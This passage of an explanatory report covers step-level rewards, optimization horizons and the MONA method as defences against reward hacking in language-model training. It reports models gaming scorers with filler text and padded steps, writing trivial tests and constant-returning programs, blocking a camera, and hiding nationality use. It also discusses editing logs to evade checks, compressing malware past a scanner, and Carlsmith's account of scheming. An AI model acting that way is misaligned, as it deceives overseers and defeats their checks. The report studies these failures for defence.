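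In the first run, a scorer called Skywork estimated the solution's chance of success after each step, and the reward was its estimate at the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from style by having the model solve problems from the 2025 competition and then rephrasing its solutions without changing the mathematics. Solutions scored 0.246 on average before training and 0.641 after, but rephrasing lowered the trained model's average to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores given by a larger version of the same scorer. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it is not evidence of better mathematics, since the model still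 solved almost none of the problems.

The second scorer, from the Qwen family, looks for the first mistake, and the reward was the score of the weakest step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates, while accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, and neither did the polite replies from Cheng and colleagues' model.

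The Qwen scorer had seemed stricter than the larger Skywork scorer on finished solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer fit, the Qwen score fell by 0.85 on average and the Skywork score by 0.45. Qwen's ability to detect mistakes did not help once the model being trained stopped writing anything that could be wrong.

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and a model this small can solve hardly any of them, so it had almost no legitimate way to raise its score. A stronger model or easier problems might have given a better result. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check of the outcome.

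### Padding, splitting and merging steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 17,000 problems. Their scorer explains its judgment of each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They built it without known answers by having another model check each solution 16 times and taking the majority judgment on each step. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to exploit the scorer in a different way under each of several reward rules.

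When the reward was just the final verdict, the model learned to add a second problem it could solve. In one case, it gave a wrong answer to a question about a morning walk and then correctly multiplied a matrix by −½. The scorer judged the matrix problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on test problems dropped to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding only responses that had exactly one answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

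The next failure occurred despite the format rules, when the model began splitting simple operations into many small steps. In this version, 60% of the reward came from the verdict and 40% from the share of steps that the scorer marked correct. The model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270, and gave the same answer both times.

Splitting an attempt into more steps raises its score because the faulty steps become a smaller fraction of the total. An attempt with four faulty steps gets 0.32 for its step share if it has 20 steps and 0.36 if it has 40. The difference is small, but it may be the main one left if all attempts at a problem get the same verdict. Rahman and colleagues' version of GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's rewards, so even a small difference can have a large effect on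 training.

A third rule had the opposite effect. It gave each step a score of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, and compared the result with the average over all steps in all attempts. Each step in a correct 20-step solution earns 0.05, but a correct solution written as one step earns 1, so the model put everything into a single step. Rahman and colleagues link the problems with step counts to the absence of "step penalties", but do not define these penalties.

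Their best-known result is more encouraging. With the format rules in place, rewarding only the scorer's final verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for rewarding correct answers. The model trained on verdicts also led on all six benchmarks when they averaged 16 attempts per problem. One possible reason is that the scorer can reject a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Training with a scorer that judged the steps without explaining its judgments gave only 44.1%. With both scorers, the step judgments informed the verdict but were not used as rewards.

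Rahman and colleagues also found one useful way to reward steps directly. They credited correct steps in attempts with above-average verdicts, blamed incorrect steps in attempts with below-average verdicts, and ignored all other steps. This raised average accuracy on three of the benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%. But without step penalties, solutions under this rule also kept getting longer, and the scorer missed most of the mistakes in them.

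### A test on video editing

Each of these math solutions takes one response. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) studied tasks that take dozens of turns, where a turn is one response from the model and may include several tool calls. They also combined step scores with a reward for the finished product and compared the results across tasks of different lengths.

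The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to edit parts of movie trailers. Zhao and colleagues made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, with 716 tasks for training and 81 from six other films for testing. There were four types of task:

- Content Selection: choose the shots that belong in a passage from a pool of 21 to 36.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends.
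- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures, then render the video.

Each finished edit received an outcome score from 0 to 1. For the first two types, a program compared the edit with the real trailer. Rough Cut scores combined such a comparison with ratings from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fine Cut scores used only the model's ratings.

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn. A turn got +1 if it produced useful new information, a verified correction or a real improvement to the edit, 0 if it was routine, and −1 if it contained an error or pointless repetition. The judge could also abstain. Each turn's score was the average of up to three votes.

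The judge reviewed ten turns at a time, including the result of each tool call. It was instructed to cite only evidence available by the turn it was scoring, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that later turns in the same batch may have influenced it. The evaluation window could therefore extend a few turns past the action. The optimization horizon for these scores was a single turn, because training gave a turn no credit for the scores of later turns.

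The model made eight attempts at each task. The training credit for a turn was

outcome advantage + λ · turn advantage

The outcome advantage compares the attempt's final score with those of the other attempts. The turn advantage compares the turn's score with the scores at the same point in the other attempts. Both are measured in standard deviations, and λ is the weight of the step scores. The first run used only outcomes (λ = 0). The second kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. The third kept it at 0.5 until update 20, then reduced it to zero by update 30, like the faded shaping bonuses described earlier.

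| Training reward | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| With step scores, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| With step scores, fading weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, step scores rose throughout training, but outcome scores fell after update 30. The trained model made 166 tool calls per attempt and ran out of turns or text budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 52 calls and 0.3% after outcome-only training. It often ran out because it was still gathering evidence when it should have been delivering a result. On Content Selection, it did about as well as a model that selects every shot, which would score 0.478.

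Under the formula, this can happen even though outcomes still count. Suppose an attempt never delivers an edit and has an outcome advantage of −0.5. A turn in which the model looks at more footage might score 1.5 standard deviations above average. At λ = 0.5, that turn's total credit is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, so training makes it more likely. The judge's rules probably added to the problem, because they allowed +1 for a new observation but gave nothing for writing a valid answer file by itself.

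Fading out the step scores preserved some of the useful behavior. The model still looked at far more images than after outcome-only training, and it wrote longer reasoning, but it ran out of budget in only 6.2% of attempts.

Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once. They repeated the tests four times, which reduces the noise in measuring a trained model but can't show how much a second training run would differ. The fading run started from the fixed-weight run's model at update 20, and they chose when to fade after seeing that run's curves. A designer with a new task wouldn't know in advance when to start fading, though a falling outcome score would be a useful warning.

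### Why the longest tasks benefited most

Fine Cut accounts for more than four-fifths of the fading run's overall lead over the outcome-only run. On the other three types, the fading run averaged 0.568 and the outcome-only run averaged 0.559. With only one run of each, that difference is too small to mean much.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut attempts mix good and bad turns more than the others do. They had the step judge label the untrained model's turns as positive, neutral or negative. In Fine Cut, 17% were positive and 36% negative, whereas in the other types 43% to 55% were positive and only 9% to 12% negative. They measured the mixture within an attempt as

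2 · min(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative turns. The measure is 0 if all the labeled turns are of one kind and 1 if the two kinds are equally common. It averaged 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other types.

Outcome-only training credits every turn in an attempt equally, so rewarding an attempt with ten good turns and ten bad ones reinforces the bad turns as much as the good ones. Step scores can differ between good and bad turns, so they add the most information when attempts contain both.

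Another reason even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training on Fine Cut may be that the habit of gathering more evidence added no turns there. On the three shorter types, the model took 32 to 38 turns after outcome-only training and 70 to 85 with the fixed weight. On Fine Cut, the untrained model already took 87 turns out of a maximum of 100, and the fixed-weight model took 85.

The explanation based on mixed turns is tentative because the labels came from the same judge that supplied the step scores. Besides length, Fine Cut differs from the other types in that only it requires sound editing and only its outcome score comes entirely from a language model. The step judge and the outcome judge are both Gemini models, so they may share preferences that the trained model learned to satisfy. Rough Cut is evidence against this, since it showed no gain even though 60% of its outcome score comes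 from the same outcome judge.

More detailed feedback did not help on its own. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to imitate, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that was given extra information. When the copy received the reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, close to the untrained model's. When it received Gemini's suggestions for the next turn, the score fell to 0.044, and the trained model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning. These runs used one attempt per task instead of eight, so they can't be compared cleanly with the others.

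### Letting a checked outcome decide

A designer can use step scores only where the outcome check gives no guidance, instead of fading them out on a schedule. In *VeriGate*, a program checks the final answers to math problems. If some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, training uses only the check. If all are wrong, they get the same reward, so GRPO can't learn from comparing them and training uses the step scores instead. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got every attempt wrong on 46% of the training problems before training and on 40% after one pass through them.

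When training relies on the step scores, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the attempt. It then compares this total with the average for the problem. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
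| Product of step scores, only if every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| Sum of later step scores, always | 21.7% |
| Sum of later step scores, only if every attempt fails | 27.8% |

Using step scores only in hopeless cases mattered far more than the formula for combining them. With the product rule, this restriction turned a large loss into a small gain.

Step scores add only a modest benefit over checked answers alone. A corrected version of GRPO that used no step scores reached 26.6%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper reports gains of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are averages of relative gains, which give small benchmarks a lot of influence. Most of the 12% comes from solving three of 30 AIME problems instead of two.

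The method can also reward padding, because adding steps with positive scores to one attempt raises its totals relative to the others. *VeriGate* includes a proof that shifting or rescaling all the totals for a problem by the same amount has no effect on training, but padding changes the totals of only one attempt. The restriction limits the effect of padding, because step scores have no influence on a problem once one attempt at it succeeds and another fails.

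In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to write a critique of two responses and choose the better one. They reward a good critique only when the choice is correct. Guessing gives the right choice half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the critique is sound. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model from 2025, wrote flawed critiques for about a quarter of its correct choices.

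A wrong choice therefore earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human's. Two models trained this way chose correctly more often than models trained on the choice alone, with a steady lead after about 70 updates. The bonus applies to a whole critique, so this is only indirect evidence about scoring single steps. But both methods ensure that a high score for reasoning can never make a wrong answer worth more than a right one to the same question, which the fixed weight in the video-editing study did not.

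### The step reward already present in group training

Finer-grained rewards don't always change much. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) rewarded a coding model for the share of tests it passed instead of only for passing them all. Reward hacking still ended up about as common, and final performance was only slightly better.

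Sullivan and Koller proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with only an outcome reward already contains an implicit step reward. Zhao and colleagues cite this result as a reason explicit step scores may be redundant.

The implicit reward comes from attempts that begin in the same way. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four begin by drawing a diagram, and three of those succeed. The other four begin by guessing a formula, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5, so each success gets a credit of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The diagram step appears in three successes and one failure, so its average credit is

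(3 · 0.5 − 1 · 0.5) / 4 = 0.25

This equals its success rate of 0.75 minus the group's average of 0.5. The guessing step gets −0.25 by the same calculation. Although GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, the shared first steps end up with credit that depends on how often they led to success. Developers who label steps by sampling continuations estimate the same quantity, but here ordinary training produces the estimate without extra sampling. There is also no learned step scorer for the model to exploit.

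The estimate is more reliable when the attempts share more steps. If only two of the eight begin with the diagram, the credit for that step is based on two outcomes. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, its remaining steps all get the same credit, whether or not they helped. Short solutions to the same math problem may overlap for much of their length, but attempts at a 60-turn editing task probably diverge after a few turns. The implicit reward would then give almost no information about which later turns helped, so an explicit step score would have more to add on a task like Fine Cut.

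## Short optimization horizons as a protection against reward hacking

In most of the examples so far, a shorter horizon made learning easier but matched the designers' intent somewhat less closely. But when the long-run reward is flawed, as in the faulty-sensor example, a longer horizon can be the worse match. The designer can then train the agent to ignore later rewards and let a person judge what will be useful later.

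### Single-step and multi-step hacking

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two types. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. A chatbot does this when it agrees with a user's mistaken belief and gets a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. An agent does this when it disables an alarm so that it can later do what the alarm would have detected.

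People usually find multi-step hacks harder to detect than single-step ones. An early step can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations that no person has seen before. There are also far more possibilities to check, since an agent that can take ten actions at each step has ten options for one step but ten billion sequences of ten steps.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, which works only if they can recognize the hack. A short optimization horizon can protect against hacks that nobody knows about, because if training gives the first step of a hack no credit for the reward that follows, the agent has no incentive to learn that step.

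### How MONA works

An agent that pursued only immediate rewards would be useless for most long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), therefore adds an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be later. Ordinary training maximizes the whole return, while MONA chooses each action to maximize

r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, which takes the place of the potential in one-step shaping.

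Suppose an agent has to update a company's database. It earns no immediate reward for making a backup first, but the overseer knows backups are useful and approves, so the agent learns to make them. Suppose the agent could also edit a log file so that a later check misses its errors. Ordinary training gives the edit credit for the better result of that check, while MONA gives it credit only if the overseer thinks editing the log is a good idea.

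The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model, and can take as long as necessary to judge an action. But its approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action, because that would bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if the agent's action can affect it and it can in turn affect a reward that counts toward the action's score. In ordinary training, an action affects later states, which affect later rewards that count toward its score, so the agent has an incentive to control both those states and those rewards. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval.

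A MONA agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry out a multi-step hack, because MONA only avoids rewarding it for setting one up. The overseer may approve the first step of a hack because it happens to look useful, and the agent may later be able to exploit that step. A model may also plan such a hack because of goals it acquired in other training.

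### Writing tests and then code

In the coding task described earlier, a language model writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 problems and held out 500 for evaluation. In the first step, a second copy of the model scored whether each of ten tests was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the second step, the program's score was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

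Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the first step received credit for the second step's score. The test score had a weight of 0.1, so ten correct tests earned 0.1. Suppose a program passes seven of ten thorough tests but all ten trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total is 0.8 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training therefore favors trivial tests, while under MONA the first step receives 0.1 for either set.

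After about 500 updates, the agent with ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, but its programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests, where the MONA agents' programs did much better. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them. The scores didn't reward thorough tests either, so the agents' habit of writing them probably came from the model's earlier training.

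MONA didn't remove the single-step hack available in this task. In the second step, a model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty on long programs reduced the incentive to do this.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the task to bring out hacking. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it but may have affected what it learned. A second experiment with the same model, on loan decisions, had a similar result, in that ordinary training taught the model to use applicants' nationality covertly and MONA did not. A third experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

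### Blocking the camera

The language-model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer horizons in a grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designer wants only one box in the hole.

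The agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. For example, if the intended route takes 6 steps, it earns 0.94, while a hack that takes 20 steps earns 1.80. The second box is worth the extra steps unless it takes more than 100 of them, which the time limit rules out. The designer counts the second box as −1, so it cancels the first.

To simulate an overseer, the team calculated the best policy by the designer's standard and used that policy's values as the approval. They then varied the optimization horizon from a single step to the full episode. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed a single box into the hole, as intended, and reward hacking increased as the horizon grew. A long enough horizon included the second reward that the agent could get by blocking the camera.

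The next experiment added random errors to the approval. The one-step agent then failed more often, because it had no other information about the future. Longer horizons helped agents solve the task by letting them take more of the actual rewards into account. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. But a designer who couldn't detect hacking would have trouble finding that horizon, because the measured reward keeps rising once hacking begins.

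With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval. In a version with four boxes, the team varied how many the agent needed to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, it appeared only at longer horizons. In a real task, the designer wouldn't know how complicated the easiest hack is, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

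A longer horizon doesn't always raise the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to get a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Only optimizing over the whole episode ensures the highest possible return.

The results so far came from exact calculation. The team also trained neural networks with PPO, and again ordinary training led to hacking while MONA led to the intended behavior. When they started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, the policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent already knows, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

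### A reproduction with learned approval

The approval in the original Camera Dropbox experiment came from perfect knowledge of what the designer wanted. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original result and then tested approval that a program had to learn.

In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, PPO agents with ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and ideal approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath took these figures from that data and did not repeat the full PPO training, so they confirm the original findings but are not an independent replication.

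For the learned approval, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

The reason may be too little training. Heath's runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With more training, the agent might learn the task or start hacking.

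The classifiers also need examples that someone has labeled as hacking. A designer who couldn't recognize hacking would have no such labels, and Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for this situation. A learned overseer for this situation would have to predict which actions people consider useful.

### Forecasts or outcomes

MONA relies on forecasts, which can encourage flattery, the problem that Liang and colleagues addressed with simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues count this flattery as single-step hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent. But they argue that feedback computed from outcomes makes multi-step hacking possible again.

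The loan experiment tested this. After the agent's first step, a frozen model finished the task, and the resulting score served as approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later actions, but it learned to influence the frozen model, and the covert use of nationality returned. The optimization horizon was still a single step, so a short horizon alone did not prevent the reward hacking.

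The two approaches have opposite weaknesses, as the television and the camera show:

| Feedback on a single step | False claim about a television | Blocking the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's forecast | Earns a high score if the overseer believes it | Earns a low score if the overseer sees no use for it |
| Score computed from the outcome | Earns a low score once the product disappoints | Earns a high score if both boxes count |

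An evaluator who saw everything that happened would also object to the blocked camera. Outcome feedback fails when the agent can influence the evidence. This can happen even in a short conversation, as it did with the dishwasher buyer described earlier, who never learned about the cheaper model.

Several options lie between a pure forecast and the real outcome. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the scores in their main experiments this way.

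An overseer could also consult a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders might predict that an action will earn a high score without revealing that it involves cheating, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve it. Simulating the outcome carries a similar risk, although the agent then has no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulation leaves out. If the overseer runs the whole task in the real world and scores the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

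The methods can be combined if the designer separates outcomes that the agent can influence from those that it can't. For a shopping assistant, a program could check each claim against the manufacturer's specifications and count the result toward the immediate reward. An overseer would forecast less certain outcomes, such as whether the customer will still be satisfied next year. The false claim would fail the check, and the assistant would get no credit for influencing next year's survey.

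Overseers could also learn from the outcomes of past cases before they judge new ones. But if those cases came from the same agent, the overseer could learn from a successful hack to approve the hack's first step next time. Farquhar and colleagues instead recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight, meaning tools and AI assistance that help people judge single actions. Neither team tested combining forecasts with hindsight.

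### Arguments against myopic training

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, argued in 2020 that training on immediate approval has large drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. Most directly, someone has to work out the value of every action in advance. Recognizing a won game of Go is easy, but explaining the value of each move requires an expert, and the best programs play moves that experts don't understand. Ordinary training lets people judge a speech by the audience's reaction or a business idea by how the business does, while approval training requires them to judge the draft or the proposal before seeing the results.

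Ngo's second argument is that, to lead a one-step agent to the best policy, each action's score must be its Q-value under that policy, which already includes all later rewards. An agent may have to think far ahead to predict such a score, so training it on one step at a time doesn't necessarily make it short-sighted.

The conversion also works in the other direction. If M(s, a) is the approval for an action, then an agent with a long horizon has the same best policy if it receives the reward

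R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. In the corridor example, with γ = 0.9, the ideal approval for stepping forward is 0.9 in square 1 and 1 in square 2. The formula gives a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the first of these steps and 1 − 0 = 1 for the second, which are the corridor's original rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the long-run value under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. If that reward is flawed, the policy can exploit the flaw. In Camera Dropbox, approval calculated this way from the flawed reward would be about 1.80 for starting the hack and 0.94 for starting the intended route, so a one-step agent would block the camera. MONA avoided this because its approval came from the designer's standard. The protection depends on the source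 of the approval as well as on the short horizon.

Defenders of myopic training accept the equivalence but argue that it doesn't show which kind of feedback people can give safely. A small mistake in a long-run reward can make a disastrous strategy optimal, but a small mistake in approval is less likely to do so because a person would have to approve each step. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited a reward for progress, but a person watching it turn away from the goal would have been unlikely to approve.

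Ngo doubts that this advantage would remain in agents capable enough to be competitive. If an overseer approves whatever seems likely to collect the most berries, the agent learns to acquire resources and power that help it collect berries. The overseer can refuse to approve such actions, but could penalize them just as well through an ordinary reward.

Ngo also argues that approval doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, following a plan that includes pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, it contains the propaganda, which may persuade the overseer to approve. If it lacks that detail, the overseer may be unable to judge good plans that depend on details, such as the design of a rocket.

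One reply is that the overseer can be more capable than the agent. In a proposal called debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an action and a person judges the arguments. The overseer would then understand more than a person working alone, and the agent would learn only strategies whose value this stronger overseer could recognize. Researchers don't yet know whether such methods can keep up with very capable agents.

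The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can judge an action without tracing all its consequences. In the coding task, a score that ignored the tests' coverage was good enough, which is some evidence that approval doesn't need to be complete. But the task had only two steps, and the model already knew how to write reasonable tests. The Camera Dropbox experiment doesn't test this, because the team calculated its approval from the solution.

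### Long episodes and long-term goals

A longer horizon might also affect an agent's goals. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be well behaved during training to gain power later, Carlsmith asks whether long episodes encourage goals that extend beyond the episode. An AI system with such goals may have a reason to protect those goals by deceiving its developers.

If each episode lasts a month, training rewards the agent for taking into account consequences within that month, but not those a trillion years later. An agent that sacrificed reward within the month for the sake of later outcomes would score lower, so training would discourage this. The same is true of a five-minute episode, so neither length directly creates longer-term goals. However, training would not discourage such goals in an agent that already has them and seeks high reward in order to protect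 them.

Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely. An agent trained on them gets more practice at predicting distant consequences, which could make it easier for such goals to form. Carlsmith describes this partly as a hazy intuition and offers no experiment to support it. A more definite risk is that an agent that cares only about reward within a given month has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if this pays off before the month ends.

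Short episodes carry a separate risk if developers use them to teach long-term goals. A company that wants an agent to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year for each training episode. It could instead reward short-term behavior that its evaluators expect to raise profit. If this works as intended, the agent will care about results long after the episode ends, so the episode's length doesn't limit how far ahead it looks.

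Forecasts also contain less information than outcomes. An evaluator may expect a plan to make the company successful in three years but not know whether it will also harm other people. Training would then not distinguish an agent that wants honest success from one that wants success by any means. MONA's approval uses the same kind of forecast, so a one-step optimization horizon doesn't rule out an agent with long-term goals. The agent may also learn to please its evaluators instead of pursuing the long-term result, which is again single-step hacking.

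### The cost in performance

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than successful ordinary training, because it doesn't maximize total reward. If the reward is correct, this is a loss, since MONA gives up good strategies the overseer doesn't expect in order to avoid unexpected failures. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake at first but later proved brilliant. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably not have approved it.

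A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the long-run value under an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. This is because the agent compares all its available actions, including the one the expert would choose, by what would happen if the expert took over afterward. Imitating the expert perfectly would only match the expert's reward.

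In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of the time, because they thought those models were weak enough for developers to find and correct reward hacking. They recommended more monitoring first. They argue that MONA becomes more useful when developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to find them all.

Training against an imperfect monitor can make misbehavior harder to detect. Suppose an agent learns to make money by sending malicious software, and a scanner detects the software. If developers penalize the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for the later profit when it compresses the software, and an overseer who hasn't thought of this trick still has no reason to approve the compression.

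More recent evidence suggests that hacking becomes more severe as tasks get longer. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the severity of reward hacking in coding agents as a gap in percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solutions had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks whose reference solutions had more than 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps but still hacked. The comparison varies task length, not the optimization horizon used in training, so it doesn't show that MONA would have helped.

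Some critics doubt that hidden multi-step hacking will be a serious problem in the models that developers use for safety research. They would rather accept a performance loss from other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. Defenders of MONA reply that developers may see the damage without recognizing its cause. A coding agent might learn to omit error checks to make its programs faster, and developers might mistake the resulting crashes for ordinary bugs. If an agent trained with MONA wrote programs that crashed less often, developers would discover the problem by comparing the two agents. They would need some practice at giving useful approval before the comparison was fair, which is a reason to start experimenting before the need is urgent.

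## When a shorter horizon causes measurable misalignment

Designers can also test whether a short horizon has done harm by comparing two agents that differ only in their horizon. This requires a proxy score, which measures how well the agent does on the objective it was trained on, and an independent measure of the intended return, which training never uses. If the proxy score rises while the independent measure falls, something is wrong with the feedback. To show that the horizon is the cause, the designer also has to repeat the training with a different evaluation window or optimization horizon and change nothing else.

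Changing only the feedback horizon takes care. A company that switches from end-of-chat ratings to ratings a month later will probably get fewer of them, and mostly from its more loyal users. It can keep the two sets comparable by collecting both ratings for the same chats and training one copy of the assistant on each set. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 can also shrink returns tenfold, and an algorithm tuned for the larger returns may then learn poorly.

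By this standard, the hindsight ratings study came close to varying only the evaluation window, and the horizon sweep in Camera Dropbox varied only the optimization horizon. The video-editing experiment with fading step scores changed only how much those scores counted, so it can't show that a short horizon caused the harm.

### One now or ten later

In this example, an agent chooses once, at the start of each 400-step episode, between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after 20 steps. The designer cares about the undiscounted total, so Jmax is 10. Whatever the agent chooses, each step also adds an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent tries each option ten times, averages the discounted returns, and from then on takes the option with the higher average.

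The later reward is worth 10γ²⁰ to the agent, so waiting is the best policy only if γ is above about 0.891. The table splits the average shortfall into the two terms defined at the start. The last column shows the shortfall when the agent tries each option 100 times instead of ten.

| γ | Value of the later reward | Chance that the agent waits | Loss from the short horizon | Loss from failed learning | Shortfall | Shortfall after 100 tries |
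|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 9 | −0.11 | 8.89 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 12% | 9 | −1.06 | 7.94 | 9.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 58% | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.28 |
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 99% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 84% | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.01 |

At γ = 0.8, the agent should take the reward of 1 by its own standard. It sometimes waits by mistake, which helps the designer, but more data removes these mistakes. At γ = 1, the agent should wait, but noise from all 400 steps sometimes hides the advantage of waiting.

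The row for γ = 0.9 is the easiest to misread. The horizon is long enough to make waiting the best policy, but discounting leaves the two options only 0.22 apart, so the agent does little better than chance. A designer who saw only the shortfalls might think the same fault caused them at 0.8 and 0.9. The designer can distinguish the two cases by adding data, which shrinks the shortfall at 0.9 and increases it at 0.8.

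Prior knowledge can act like extra data. *POMRL* (2022), which studies planning with estimated models, found that the best γ also rose when the agent relied more on accurate prior knowledge of the environment. A fair comparison of horizons therefore gives every agent the same prior knowledge.

### Ruling out other causes

A useful first test is to use the training feedback to score a policy that does well on the independent measure. In the example, always waiting scores 0.12 at γ = 0.8, compared with 1 for never waiting, so the feedback ranks the wrong choice higher. At γ = 0.9, always waiting scores 1.22, so the feedback ranks the two correctly and the agent failed to learn from it.

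Weak exploration can produce the same poor behavior as a short horizon if the agent never comes across the later reward. A control run can test for this by starting from a policy that already earns that reward. If the agent keeps the policy, the original run probably never found it. If training drives the agent away from it, poor exploration can't be the whole explanation.

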